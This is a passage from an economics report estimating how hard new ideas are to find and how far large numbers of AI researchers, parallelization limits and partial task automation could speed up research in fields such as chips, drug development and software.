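These examples show that TFP is unreliable over a single decade or for a single country. But mismeasurement would have to be enormous to explain the whole fall in research productivity. If β were zero, a 23-fold rise in research input would have raised the growth of technology 23-fold, for example from 1 percent a year in the 1930s to 23 percent in the 2000s. The unmeasured benefits of free websites are very unlikely to be that large. A smaller error would still change the estimate of β. If technology had really grown by 3 percent a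 year throughout, instead of 1.5 percent, the estimate would fall from 3.4 to 1.7.

Guzey and colleagues also try to overturn the result for chips while keeping the percentage definition. They first reduce the factor of 18 to 8 by using Bloom and colleagues' own narrower count. They then reduce it to 4 by assuming that only half of the remaining research concerned transistor density, to 1 by assuming that the average researcher had become a quarter as productive, and to one half by assuming that ageing companies make research twice as hard. Only the reduction to 8 is based on data. They call the exercise hypothetical and find it implausible that the number of researchers needed had stayed the same. Even a factor of 4 would leave β for chips at about 0.1, and the difference between that and 0.2 is small compared with the values for crops.

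### Are researchers less talented than they used to be?

The economists Ekerdt and Wu argue that if the people best suited to research take it up first, a growing workforce has to recruit people who are less and less suited to it. Average effectiveness (e) then falls, and research input grows more slowly than the number of researchers. Anyone who measures research input by counting researchers will mistake the difference for ideas getting harder to find.

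Bloom and colleagues' measure of research input already gives less weight to researchers who earn less, rather than counting every researcher equally. One weakness they see is that the average graduate may become less able as more people go to college. Graduates' earnings would then rise too slowly, and the measure would overstate the growth of research input. They got similar results when they used income per person instead of graduates' earnings.

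The correction works only to the extent that pay reflects talent. Guzey and colleagues cite studies of mathematically gifted young Americans, in which those in the top quarter of a percent were 6 to 18 times as likely to reach milestones such as a patent or a science doctorate as those just inside the top 1 percent. Salaries rarely differ that much, partly because employers cannot capture the full value of a discovery. The correction could therefore have missed some decline in talent. If the missed decline were 1 percent a year, enough to halve average talent since the 1930s, β for the American economy would be about 2.7 instead of 3.4. β would be zero only if average talent had fallen by a factor of 41.

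Some estimates of β include a loss of average talent as more people become researchers. These estimates are too pessimistic for AI systems that do research, because every copy of a system is as able as the first.

### Have ideas held up while growth has slowed?

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) question this finding in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, using a much larger dataset. They followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years and split research productivity into two steps, the number of patents firms get from their research and the growth they get from those patents. Bloom and colleagues compare research directly with growth, so they cannot tell which step has weakened.

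For the first step, Fort and colleagues estimated the percentage by which a firm's patents rise when its research input rises by one percent. They also estimated, for successive five-year periods, whether firms in general were patenting less than their research input would predict. The 2025 version of the paper uses six measures of research input and five samples of firms, and counts patents, citations by outsiders and "breakthrough" patents. The response of all three to research input was flat or rising. Fort and colleagues also find that average patents per unit of research have risen, and that patenting shows no systematic decline after allowing for research input.

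For the second step, they find that firms whose patents grow faster also raise their output per worker faster, and that this link has stayed fairly steady for four decades, although, according to the abstract of the 2025 version, its strength differs by type of idea. What has declined is the growth that remains after they allow for patents. Suppose that in the 1980s a firm whose patents did not grow raised its output per worker by 2 percent a year, and a firm whose patents grew quickly managed 3 percent. If the figures were now 1 and 2 percent, growth in patents would still be worth one percentage point, but both firms would be growing more slowly. (These numbers are invented.)

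On this account, aggregate growth is slow because of a drag on all firms, regardless of their research. The paper does not identify the drag. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American research organisation, suggests several possible causes. New methods may be spreading more slowly from the best firms to the rest. Slower growth of the labour supply may have reduced the number of new firms, and established companies may be using political connections to hold back competitors. EIG concludes that many more ideas from AI might not bring a productivity boom. That conclusion only partly follows. If the link between patents and growth is as strong as ever, additional ideas should still add as much growth as they used to, even if the drag keeps total growth low.

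One objection to counting patents is that the size of the advance behind each one can vary enormously. Firms can file more patents for the same research because the law favours it or because they want to deter competitors. If the average patent now covers a smaller improvement, patents per unit of research can rise even as ideas get harder to find. Herzer noted that the number of American patents has grown far faster than output per worker since 1980. For most of the twentieth century, by contrast, patent statistics fitted the assumption that a steady flow of ideas produces steady growth.

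Fort and colleagues answer part of this objection with their counts of citations and breakthroughs, which should rise less if firms are just filing more trivial patents. But citations are an imperfect check, because new patents cite old ones, so citations rise with the number of patents. The steady link between patents and firm growth is better evidence, because it suggests patents have not become worthless to the firms that hold them.

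The link is weaker evidence of what a patent is worth to everyone else. A firm gains from other firms' research as well as its own, so if new ideas had become smaller, every firm would gain less from the others. This loss would appear in the decline common to all firms, which Fort and colleagues separate from the effect of ideas. Their results are therefore compatible with ideas getting harder to find for the economy as a whole.

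The periods also differ. Bloom and colleagues calculate that research productivity in the American economy fell 41-fold, but it fell by a factor of only 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s. It fell by a factor of about 24 before then, and a 45-year panel cannot cover most of that earlier decline. A drag on firms' growth also does little to explain the chip industry, where research input rose 18-fold and growth did not slow.

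### Which values of β to use

There is good evidence that steady percentage growth has required ever more research for chips, for most crops and for the American economy since the 1930s. The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find everywhere is weaker. For chips, the claim fails if progress is measured by the number of transistors added instead of percentage growth. For medicine, it depends on the unit used to measure progress, and for American firms since about 1980, it depends on how much a patent is worth. It is also unclear how much of the fall in research productivity comes from ideas themselves becoming harder to find, and how much from the way firms and laboratories work.

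A β of 3.4 is probably too high for a whole economy, because most of the likely errors inflate it. Lowering λ from 1 to 3/4 reduces β to about 2.7, but r stays near 0.3 because λ and β fall together. An unmeasured fall in talent of 1 percent a year would alone reduce β to 2.7, and technology growing twice as fast as measured would alone reduce it to 1.7. All three changes together would reduce β to about 1.1 and raise r to about 0.7. A sensible range of β for the economy is therefore 1 to 3.5. The upper half deserves more weight because the rise in research input is on record, while the corrections for talent and mismeasured growth are suppositions.

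Estimates for individual technologies fall well outside that range, from 0.1 or 0.2 for chips to about 7 for corn using the narrower count of research. The economy-wide estimate is therefore a poor guide to any one field, and AI research needs its own estimates.

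## Does progress keep pace when many more researchers work at once?

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, so in their calculations doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. This assumption may be adequate when the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, but it is much riskier for AI, which could quickly multiply that number.

### Why twice the staff need not double the pace

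Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing, so more researchers help only if they can divide a problem into different useful tasks, work on them at the same time and combine the results. Phil Trammell is head of economics at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends.

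The most obvious loss comes from duplicated work. *Coordination Frictions and Economic Growth* (Gabrovski, 2018) models firms that each choose a research project without coordinating. As a simple illustration, suppose 100 teams each pick one of 100 promising projects at random. On average they cover 63 projects, because many teams pick the same ones. With 200 teams they cover 87, and with 400 they cover 98. The first doubling therefore raises output by 37 percent and the second by only 13 percent. λ falls from about 0.45 to about 0.18, so it need not stay the same as a field grows.

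Returns would often diminish even if someone assigned the teams to different projects. Suppose a problem has many possible solutions, each with a 10 percent chance of working, and one success is enough. Ten teams trying different solutions have a 65 percent chance of success, and twenty teams have an 88 percent chance. Trying the solutions one after another would be cheaper, since the work could stop at the first success, but it would take longer.

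Coordination also takes time. Ten researchers form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, while a hundred form 4,950. A large group can appoint managers and divide into departments, but then some members are managing instead of doing research.

Finally, some steps have to wait for the results of others. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which asks how we could tell that a huge crash programme would be enough to build human-level AI, treats this as a main test of what money can achieve. Extra investment helps most when there are several approaches to try at once and tests give quick results. It helps much less when researchers must solve one sub-problem before starting the next, or when a test takes a long time in the physical world. Suppose a project takes twelve months, with nine months of work that more people could share and three months of steps that must follow one another. Ten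 times as many people could finish in just under four months, but no number of people could finish in less than three.

### What the published estimates say

Sequeira and Neves (2020) statistically combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis, *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*. Their average estimate of λ is around 0.2. If that is right, doubling research input speeds up progress by only 15 percent, and multiplying it by ten speeds up progress by less than 60 percent.

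The estimate of 0.2 may be too low. Technology and research input usually rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. Errors in measuring research input also tend to pull the estimate towards zero. Sequeira and Neves find that estimates tend to be higher in studies that measure input by the number of researchers, and in those that use instrumental variables, a method that relies on changes in research with an outside cause. They also find some evidence of publication bias, so the published estimates may not represent all the estimates researchers obtained.

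### When chance decides who gets a grant

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used an outside cause of this kind to study the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American agency that funds more medical research than any other body in the world. Comparing well-funded and poorly funded areas would be misleading, because money may go to areas that are about to produce more inventions anyway.

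The NIH's funding rules make it possible to avoid this problem. Committees of scientists rank the applications in their field, and each institute, such as the National Cancer Institute, funds applications in order of rank until its money runs out. Luck largely determines which applications fall just above or just below the cutoff. Azoulay and colleagues took the 25 applications on either side of each cutoff and calculated how much money each research area would have received if half of its applications in that group had succeeded. They then subtracted this from what the area actually received. In their example, an area has five applications near the cutoff, each for $2 million, so its expected funding is $5 million. If only two succeed, it receives $4 million, a shortfall of $1 million, and if three succeed, it has a windfall of $1 million.

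They linked these windfalls to later patents by drug and biotechnology companies, using over 14,000 combinations of disease, scientific field and year. An extra $10 million in funding led to 2.7 more patents. A 1 percent increase in funding led to 0.44 percent more patents in related areas and 0.72 percent more patents that directly cited NIH-funded research.

The lower figure is more useful as an estimate of λ. A company that cites public research in a patent might otherwise have paid for the research itself and obtained the patent anyway. The count of related patents includes those that cite no NIH research, so it accounts for any private research that public money displaced. Both figures are imprecise. Judging by its standard error, the 0.44 estimate is consistent with values from about 0 to 0.9. Estimates that don't rely on the windfalls are somewhat higher, at 0.59 and 0.76.

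The results are similar for important patents, which suggests that the extra patents were not all trivial. A 1 percent increase in funding led to roughly 0.6 percent more patents on drugs that had reached the last stage of clinical trials or the market. Half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for, so counting only results for the same disease would miss much of the benefit.

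This comparison comes closer to measuring λ than one over decades, because it covers research areas at the same time, with roughly the same stock of knowledge. But a value below 1 need not mean duplication. If committees recognise the best projects, extra money goes to weaker ones. Near the cutoff, an application's rank did not predict its results, but Azoulay and colleagues mention a study by Li and Agha that covered all funded grants and found that better scores went with better results.

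The windfalls were also small and unexpected. The extra money paid for projects that scientists had already proposed and were ready to carry out. If funding rose tenfold everywhere, the NIH would need many new scientists and many projects that nobody has yet thought of, so returns could be much lower. But a lasting increase that scientists could see coming might do more, because it would give people time to move into the field.

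### Extrapolating to a million times as many researchers

Most of the evidence on λ concerns changes far smaller than those automated research could bring. Even the 23-fold rise in American research input since the 1930s took about eighty years. In that time researchers founded new specialities and journals and learned to use computers and the internet, all of which made it easier for many of them to work at once. A million extra researchers arriving within a year would have to manage with the methods that already existed.

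If we extrapolate anyway, we get the initial speedups in the table. Progress then slows because later ideas are harder.

| λ | Where the value comes from | Twice the research input | Ten times | A million times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Average in Sequeira and Neves | 1.15 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 0.44 | Azoulay and colleagues, related patents | 1.36 | 2.8 | 440 |
| 0.72 | Azoulay and colleagues, citing patents | 1.65 | 5.2 | 21,000 |
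| 1 | Assumption of Bloom and colleagues | 2 | 10 | 1,000,000 |

The choice of λ makes a modest difference if the number of researchers doubles, but if it grows a millionfold, progress could become 16 times or many thousands of times as fast, depending on λ.

Fields with the same r can respond at different speeds, and the gap becomes very wide when research input grows fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 3/4 and a β of 2.4, which gives an r of about 0.31. It calculates that a decade of growth in AI research effort would bring technology to around 50 times its starting level, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the usual pace. Such results depend heavily on λ, even when r is fixed. If technology starts out growing 1 percent a year and research input then rises fivefold every year for ten years, technology improves about 30-fold with λ at 3/4 and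 β at 2.4, but only 1.8-fold with λ at 0.2 and β at 0.64, which give the same r.

### Trammell's ceiling

Every row of the table assumes that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. Enough researchers could then produce any speed of progress, even if λ is low. Trammell argues in a July 2026 paper that this can't be right.

His example is a robot factory that wants to make robots faster or more cheaply. He argues that no number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes with only today's tools. They would have to find, implement and test improvements, probably over several rounds, before productivity rose much. The usual equation has no such limit. If the factory's productivity normally doubles in ten years and λ is 0.5, the equation implies that about 280 billion times as many engineers could double it in ten minutes.

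Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on the research input that a field can use at any one time. The ceiling depends on what he calls parallelization technology, meaning whatever helps people or machines divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the production line, for example, would let the engineers test many changes at once. Anthropic's "agent teams", which coordinate the work of many AI agents, are another example. If P is the ceiling, his proposal amounts to changing the idea production function to

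growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × (the smaller of e·S and P)^λ

When research input is below the ceiling P, the ceiling has no effect. Above P, more researchers add nothing until P rises. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, which would explain why we can learn so little about the ceiling from historical data.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* had suggested a milder version of the idea. If a growing population of AI researchers takes on the most easily divided tasks first, those added later must work on tasks that are harder to divide. λ would then fall gradually as research input rose, perhaps without a sharp ceiling.

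### Three ways it could go

Better technology also raises the ceiling. Trammell distinguishes three cases by how fast the ceiling rises compared with technology and research input. In the first, it rises at least as fast as research input, and the standard models' conclusions hold. In the second, it rises more slowly than research input but faster than technology, so growth still accelerates, but less quickly. In the third, it rises just fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth. Automation may then raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

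A hypothetical laboratory shows how much these cases differ. AI does all of its research, and each doubling of technology quadruples the number of AI researchers it can run on the same computers. Growth starts at 10 percent a year, λ and β are both 1, and the ceiling starts equal to research input. The table shows how many years the laboratory needs to reach each level of technology, depending on how much the ceiling rises with each doubling of technology.

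| Technology (start = 1) | Ceiling quadruples (first case) | Ceiling triples (second case) | Ceiling doubles (third case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 years | 5.7 years | 6.9 years |
| 4 | 7.5 years | 9.5 years | 13.9 years |
| 16 | 9.4 years | 13.7 years | 27.7 years |
| 1,000 | 10.0 years | 16.8 years | 69 years |

In the first case, the growth rate doubles each time technology doubles. In the second it rises by half, and in the third it stays at 10 percent. The equation gives infinite technology after 10 years in the first case and about 17 years in the second. Economists call this a singularity, although physical limits that the model leaves out would presumably stop growth well before then. The three cases look much alike at first, so even good early data might not distinguish them.

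Growth in the third case could still be fast, because it also depends on how high the initial ceiling is. If the laboratory could use ten times the research input it started with, growth would accelerate to 100 percent a year before levelling off, even if the ceiling only doubled each time technology doubled.

Forecasts of very fast progress mostly come from models without a ceiling. According to *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, studies of AI and growth nearly always use a semi-endogenous model. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple simulation in which fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. A ceiling that rose too slowly could delay that singularity or prevent it.

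Trammell still expects automated research to speed up innovation greatly, and thinks it will probably bring about a technological explosion. He objects to the usual evidence for an explosion, which is that AI algorithms have improved faster than research input has grown. A later section discusses that comparison. In his model too, there would be no explosion if algorithms had improved more slowly than research input grew. But if they have improved faster, he argues, we still need to know how quickly the ceiling rises.

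He makes a good case that some ceiling exists at any moment. But nobody has measured how high it is, and a ceiling far above any research input AI could supply in the next few decades would make no practical difference.

### Why AI research has a ceiling too

Trammell shows that AI developers could not avoid the problem by running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result. If a model has 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it behaves, and each can take only two values, there are 2^(10 trillion) possible models. With today's technology, storing them all would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

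Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and their choices depend on earlier results. Experiments also have what Trammell calls serial depth, because they consist partly of computations that must wait for other computations. During training, for instance, a computer adjusts the model many times over, and each adjustment starts from the result of the one before. More computers let a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but they don't shorten this chain. Faster chips or better methods can. If an experiment takes a month and its result decides what to try next, a laboratory gets through at most twelve rounds a year, whether it runs ten experiments in each round or ten thousand. (Whether it has enough computing power for ten thousand is a separate question.)

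The other limit in Trammell's account is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid overlapping plans, learn from one another's results, spread out over the promising directions and fit their work together. Better coordination methods can raise this limit, but finding them is itself a research problem on which progress is also limited.

### Are AI researchers easier to coordinate than people?

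A new human researcher needs years of education and then months to learn how a laboratory works, whereas a new copy of an AI system can start with everything the existing copies have learned. All the copies can also share code, records of experiments and results immediately. Trammell accepts that switching from human to AI researchers could raise the ceiling a great deal, but he expects this jump to happen only once, so a population of AI researchers that kept growing fast enough could still reach the new ceiling.

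AI researchers may become more intelligent as well as more numerous. The product e·S treats doubling researchers' effectiveness the same as doubling their number, but the two affect crowding differently. A researcher who thinks twice as fast gets through a series of dependent steps in half the time, without adding another person who might duplicate the work. Better judgement about which experiments to run would also help by reducing the number of rounds. λ could therefore be higher for gains in ability than for gains in numbers, although the experiments themselves would still take time.

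*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the capability of AI researchers from their number by writing effective AI labour as C^γ × K, where C is capability and K is the number of researchers, measured by the computing power that runs them. If γ is 2, doubling capability is worth as much as quadrupling the number of researchers. According to the paper, the effect of capability on research effort is the hardest part of the model to measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also treats more capable AI researchers separately from more efficient ones.

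Copies of one AI system currently tend to make the same mistakes and have the same ideas, so a thousand of them may explore much less than a thousand people would. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But artificial neural networks are much easier to alter than human brains. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to build AI teams more varied than any human team if they invest in further training for individual copies and in systems that keep learning as they work.

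He also points out that AI systems presumably won't leave a leading laboratory to found a competitor, as human researchers do. In some growth models, this alone would speed up technological development considerably.

### An experiment with growing teams of AI agents

Trammell proposes measuring the effect of crowding directly by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem and the same amount of time, and recording how much progress each team makes. He suggests the problem of training NanoGPT, a small language model with publicly available code, more efficiently. The experiment would show at what team size extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating it with better coordination tools would show how far investment in such tools can raise that team size.

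If λ is constant, every tenfold increase in the number of agents should multiply the speed of progress by the same factor, for example by 3.2 if λ is 0.5. If there is a ceiling, the gains should shrink and eventually disappear. The experiment has to separate the effect of crowding from the rising difficulty of new ideas, as Trammell stresses. A larger team uses up the easy improvements sooner and spends more time on hard ones, so comparing total progress after a week would make crowding look worse than it is. Comparing how long each team takes to reach the same level of improvement would largely avoid this, because the teams would have faced problems of similar difficulty.

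The history of such a problem could provide further evidence. If past improvements work independently, different researchers could have found them at the same time, but if each works only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in order.

Results for NanoGPT may not apply to the largest AI systems. A small model trains quickly, so agents can go through many rounds of experiments in a week. Research that depends on training runs lasting months would have a lower ceiling on progress. In July 2026 Trammell wrote that the question had barely been studied, although the ceiling could determine how much a very large population of AI researchers would achieve.

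## How much can AI speed up research when it does only some of the tasks?

Crowding limits research when there are too many researchers. Even a small team faces a different limit, because AI may do some of a project's tasks very well and others not at all. So far, this report has treated AI as a simple increase in the research input to the idea production function. The size of that increase depends on what happens to the tasks that AI leaves to people.

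### Amdahl's law

The simplest answer comes from computing. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of a whole program when only part of it runs faster. If a share p of the running time becomes k times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/k)

A ten-month research project might consist of five months of reading, coding and data analysis and five months of laboratory experiments. If AI does the reading, coding and analysis ten times as fast, the project takes five and a half months, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did those tasks instantly, the experiments would still take five months, so AI can't more than double the project's speed unless it also helps with the experiments. If experiments took only one of the ten months, the limit would be a tenfold speed-up.

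Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of every step, but researchers can often substitute one kind of work for another. A chemist with unlimited simulations, for example, might need fewer experiments. The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily researchers can make such substitutions. If σ is 0, they can't make any. If it is between 0 and 1, plenty of one kind of work partly makes up for a shortage of another, but the scarce kind still limits overall progress. If it is above 1, they could manage without the scarce kind altogether.

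### Researchers on fewer tasks

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies this reasoning to the idea production function. In its model, research consists of many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1. Automation lets researchers concentrate on fewer tasks, so if machines take over half of them, the same researchers can spend twice as long on each of the others. But as machines become more plentiful, the work that only people can do comes to determine the speed of progress.

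If β is above zero, a single round of automation raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, like the tool that made researchers ten times as effective overnight. The result changes if machines keep taking over a constant fraction q of the remaining tasks each year. Researchers' effectiveness then grows at the rate q / (1 − σ), and with λ = 1

long-run growth rate of A = (growth rate of S + q / (1 − σ)) / β

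Suppose β is 3, σ is one half, and the number of researchers grows by 3 percent a year. If machines take over 2 percent of the remaining tasks every year, long-run growth is 2.3 percent a year instead of 1 percent. Machines that started with none of the tasks would do about 87 percent of them after a century. The formula also requires machines to multiply fast enough that their work never becomes scarce.

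If σ were exactly 1, even a single round of automation would permanently raise growth. If it were above 1, growth would explode without any further automation, because machines could replace researchers entirely. Aghion and colleagues regard this as a reason to assume that σ is below 1. Clancy explains in *What if we could automate invention?* that growth in that case accelerates rapidly only if machines take over all of invention, although Aghion and colleagues construct an example that doesn't need complete automation.

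### A laboratory with a fixed budget

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the task view to a single laboratory or research field. (He is the economist who studied the burden of knowledge, and he wrote the 2019 paper with Aghion and Charles Jones.) The laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it between people and machines so as to make the fastest possible progress. Machines include AI, but also microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators. Three quantities determine the result:

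- γ (gamma) is the share of research tasks that machines do. A laboratory without machines would spend equal time on every task in the model, so γ is also the share of researchers' time that the automated tasks would otherwise take.
- M is how good machines are at their tasks on average. The average gives extra weight to the tasks they do badly.
- θ (theta) describes how strongly tasks depend on one another. Benjamin Jones assumes that it is below zero. It is another way of writing the elasticity of substitution, since σ = 1/(1−θ). If θ is −1, σ is one half, and as θ becomes more negative, σ approaches zero.

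(These are his letters. His θ is not the scale constant in the idea production function, and his γ has nothing to do with the exponent on AI capability mentioned earlier.)

If r is the amount of work that gets done on a task, the speed of progress is proportional to

(average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

With θ = −1, this is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the smallest values, whereas θ = 1 would give the ordinary average. For two equally important tasks with r values of 1 and 100, the harmonic mean is about 2 and the ordinary average is 50.5.

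The laboratory uses a machine only if it does more work per dollar than a person. If an analysis costs $20 when a researcher does it and $5 when AI does it, AI does four times as much work per dollar. M measures quality in these terms, so a machine that does the same work more cheaply counts the same as one that does it faster.

### The limit with infinitely good machines

Suppose a laboratory starts with no machines at all. Then machines take over a share γ of its tasks and do them perfectly, instantly and for free. The laboratory can spend its whole budget on people who do the remaining tasks, so each of those tasks gets 1/(1−γ) times as much work as before. The unlimited supply of machine work also makes up for part of the remaining scarcity, which speeds up progress by a further factor of (1−γ)^(−1/|θ|). Multiplying the two gives

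speed-up = (1−γ)^(−(1 + 1/|θ|))

If half the tasks are automated and θ is −1, each factor is 2 and the speed-up is 4. If tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, the second factor is 1 and the speed-up is 2, as in Amdahl's law.

| Share of tasks that machines do | No substitution (σ = 0) | θ = −1 (σ = 1/2) | θ = −1/2 (σ = 2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
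| 50% | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Benjamin Jones (2026) gave a speed-up of 2 when AI does half the tasks, with θ at −1. He took the harmonic mean of 1 and infinity, which assumes that the work on each remaining task is unchanged. At the same θ, the speed-up is 4 only if the laboratory moves its money and people to the remaining tasks. A programmer can't become a laboratory biologist overnight, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to the first years after a breakthrough.

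Laboratories do seem to make this move eventually. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, cite a study showing that after Google DeepMind introduced AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, specialist laboratories hired more biologists to check and interpret its predictions.

The speed-ups in the table are increases in research input per dollar. Progress speeds up by the same factor if λ is 1, as Benjamin Jones in effect assumes by making progress proportional to the budget, and by less if λ is lower. In either case, these are initial gains that shrink as ideas get harder to find.

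### Better machines or more tasks?

Laboratories already use machines. About two thirds of R&D spending in the United States and other rich countries goes on labour, so Benjamin Jones often takes the machines' share to be one third. He shows that if machines become 1 percent better, progress speeds up in the short run by a percentage equal to this share, or about a third of 1 percent.

For example, a laboratory with a budget of $3 million might spend $1 million on machines and $2 million on people. If its machines become 3 percent more productive, it can get the same machine work for about $30,000 less. That saving is 1 percent of its budget, and spending it on more research speeds up progress by 1 percent.

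One third is probably too high a share for AI, because much non-labour spending goes on buildings and materials. When σ is below 1, each further improvement in machines also brings a smaller gain, because machine work takes up less of the budget as it gets cheaper.

To illustrate larger changes, Benjamin Jones assumes that machines now do half the tasks and account for a third of spending, and that θ is −1. These figures imply that machines cost about a quarter of what people would for the same tasks. The table shows how much progress would initially speed up from this starting point.

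| Change | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Machines become twice as good at their present tasks | 1.2 |
| Machines become ten times as good at their present tasks | 1.7 |
| Machines become infinitely good at their present tasks | 2.25 |
| AI becomes infinitely good at half of the machines' present tasks, and other machines stay the same | 1.44 |
| Machines get no better but take over 80% of people's tasks | 1.9 |
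| Machines get no better but take over all of people's tasks | 2.25 |
| Machines become ten times as good and take over 80% of people's tasks | 9.6 |
| Machines become infinitely good and take over 25% of people's tasks | 4 |
| Machines become infinitely good and take over 90% of people's tasks | 225 |

The limit of 2.25 for infinitely good machines is lower than the 4 in the previous table only because this laboratory already has some machines. They make its progress about 1.78 times as fast as that of a laboratory without any, and 1.78 × 2.25 ≈ 4.

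If machines stay as they are, replacing every researcher with them multiplies progress by only 2.25, because a fourfold cost advantage cannot make research more than four times as fast as it would be with people alone. Making machines ten times as good multiplies progress by 1.7, and giving them 80 percent of people's tasks multiplies it by 1.9, but doing both multiplies it by almost 10. Beyond a certain point, widening the range of tasks matters more, because further improvement at the existing ones has almost no effect.

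### How strongly do research tasks depend on one another?

The gains depend heavily on θ, and the evidence on θ is limited. Benjamin Jones relies mainly on a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found that θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. But they estimated it from differences between the people on a team, not between machines. How much a weak co-author harms a paper may not show how far a million simulations can replace an experiment. Until somebody measures this directly, a θ of −1 is only a reasonable assumption.

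He also argues from experience. His computer takes a minute to do the matrix calculation for one large regression, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that pace. Microscopes and telescopes improved enormously on the naked eye, but researchers still can't cure many diseases or say what dark matter is. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the slow progress may be partly due to rising difficulty rather than a bottleneck. As problems get harder, research input can grow greatly without speeding up progress, as happened with computer chips.

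Mistakes are another reason to think that tasks depend on one another. In the 2026 talk, Benjamin Jones contrasted an exam, where 98 percent is an excellent mark, with a rocket, where a failure in the other 2 percent can destroy it. If a project has fifty steps and AI gets each one right 98 percent of the time, the chance that it gets all fifty right is only 36 percent. People then have to check its work, which adds a new task. Reliable AI that can check itself would therefore be worth much more than you would guess from its exam results.

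### Drug development

To find a cancer drug, researchers identify a mutation that drives the disease and work out the structure of the protein involved. They study how chemical changes to the protein affect what it does in the cell, and look for a compound that blocks it without serious side effects. Then they test the compound in cells, animals and finally people. AlphaFold helps with one of these steps by predicting the protein's basic shape. Benjamin Jones considers AlphaFold a huge achievement, but thinks it will not make cancer drug discovery ten times as fast, because so many of the other steps are experimental.

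Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, is more hopeful. Agrawal and colleagues quote him as saying that designing a drug takes ten years on average and that AI might reduce this to months or even weeks. Suppose four of those years go to research and design and six to tests in animals and people (an invented split). If AI cut the first part to one month, a new drug would still take just over six years, so development would be about 1.6 times as fast. To speed it up further, AI would have to shorten the tests, but a trial that has to show whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years.

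Benjamin Jones's model measures progress per dollar and doesn't include how long research takes, so it doesn't capture this difference between cost and delay. A company that saves money on design can run more trials at once. The number of new drugs each year might then double, but each drug would take nearly as long to develop as before, so patients would have to wait years for the first of the extra drugs.

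### Software

Software is a more favourable case, because programmers already do nearly all their work on computers. AI can write a program, run it and check whether it works without waiting for someone to do a lab experiment. Benjamin Jones groups software design with pure mathematics, where he thinks a superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously. But he doesn't estimate γ for software or drug development, so his comparison suggests that AI can speed up software more, but not how much more.

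Tests of AI systems could supply such estimates. PaperBench, one of the tests he discusses, measures how well AI can replicate 20 machine-learning papers, with the work divided into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best system he reports scored 21 percent. If γ were 21 percent and AI did those tasks perfectly and for free, replication would be about 1.3 times as fast with no substitution between tasks, and 1.6 times as fast with θ at −1. The score dates from 2025, and newer systems should do better. Replication also leaves out choosing what to study, which the original researchers have already done. AI may speed up AI research less than it speeds up ordinary programming, because AI experiments need a great deal of computing power.

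### Choosing what to test

These calculations assume that AI helps with the tasks it doesn't do only by freeing up people's time for them. That is too pessimistic if AI also helps researchers decide what to test. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If AI improved those decisions, experiments would be more valuable even if they took just as long.

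Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, model this as a search through combinations. For example, a drug might be made from some selection of 30 chemical components. Each component is either included or left out, so there are 2^30 possible drugs, or more than a billion. A predictive model assigns every combination a probability of success. The laboratory tests the most promising one first and works down the list until it finds a success or the next candidate's chances no longer justify the cost of a test.

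Suppose each test has a 1 percent chance of success. The laboratory then needs 100 tests on average to find something that works. If AI raises the chance to 5 percent, the laboratory needs 20. People and laboratory equipment still do the testing, but the same number of tests yields five times as many successes on average.

The benefit of choosing better what to test depends on how often tests fail today. If one in ten drug candidates got through its trials, choosing candidates perfectly could multiply the number of successful drugs by ten at most. If half got through, it could at most double the number.

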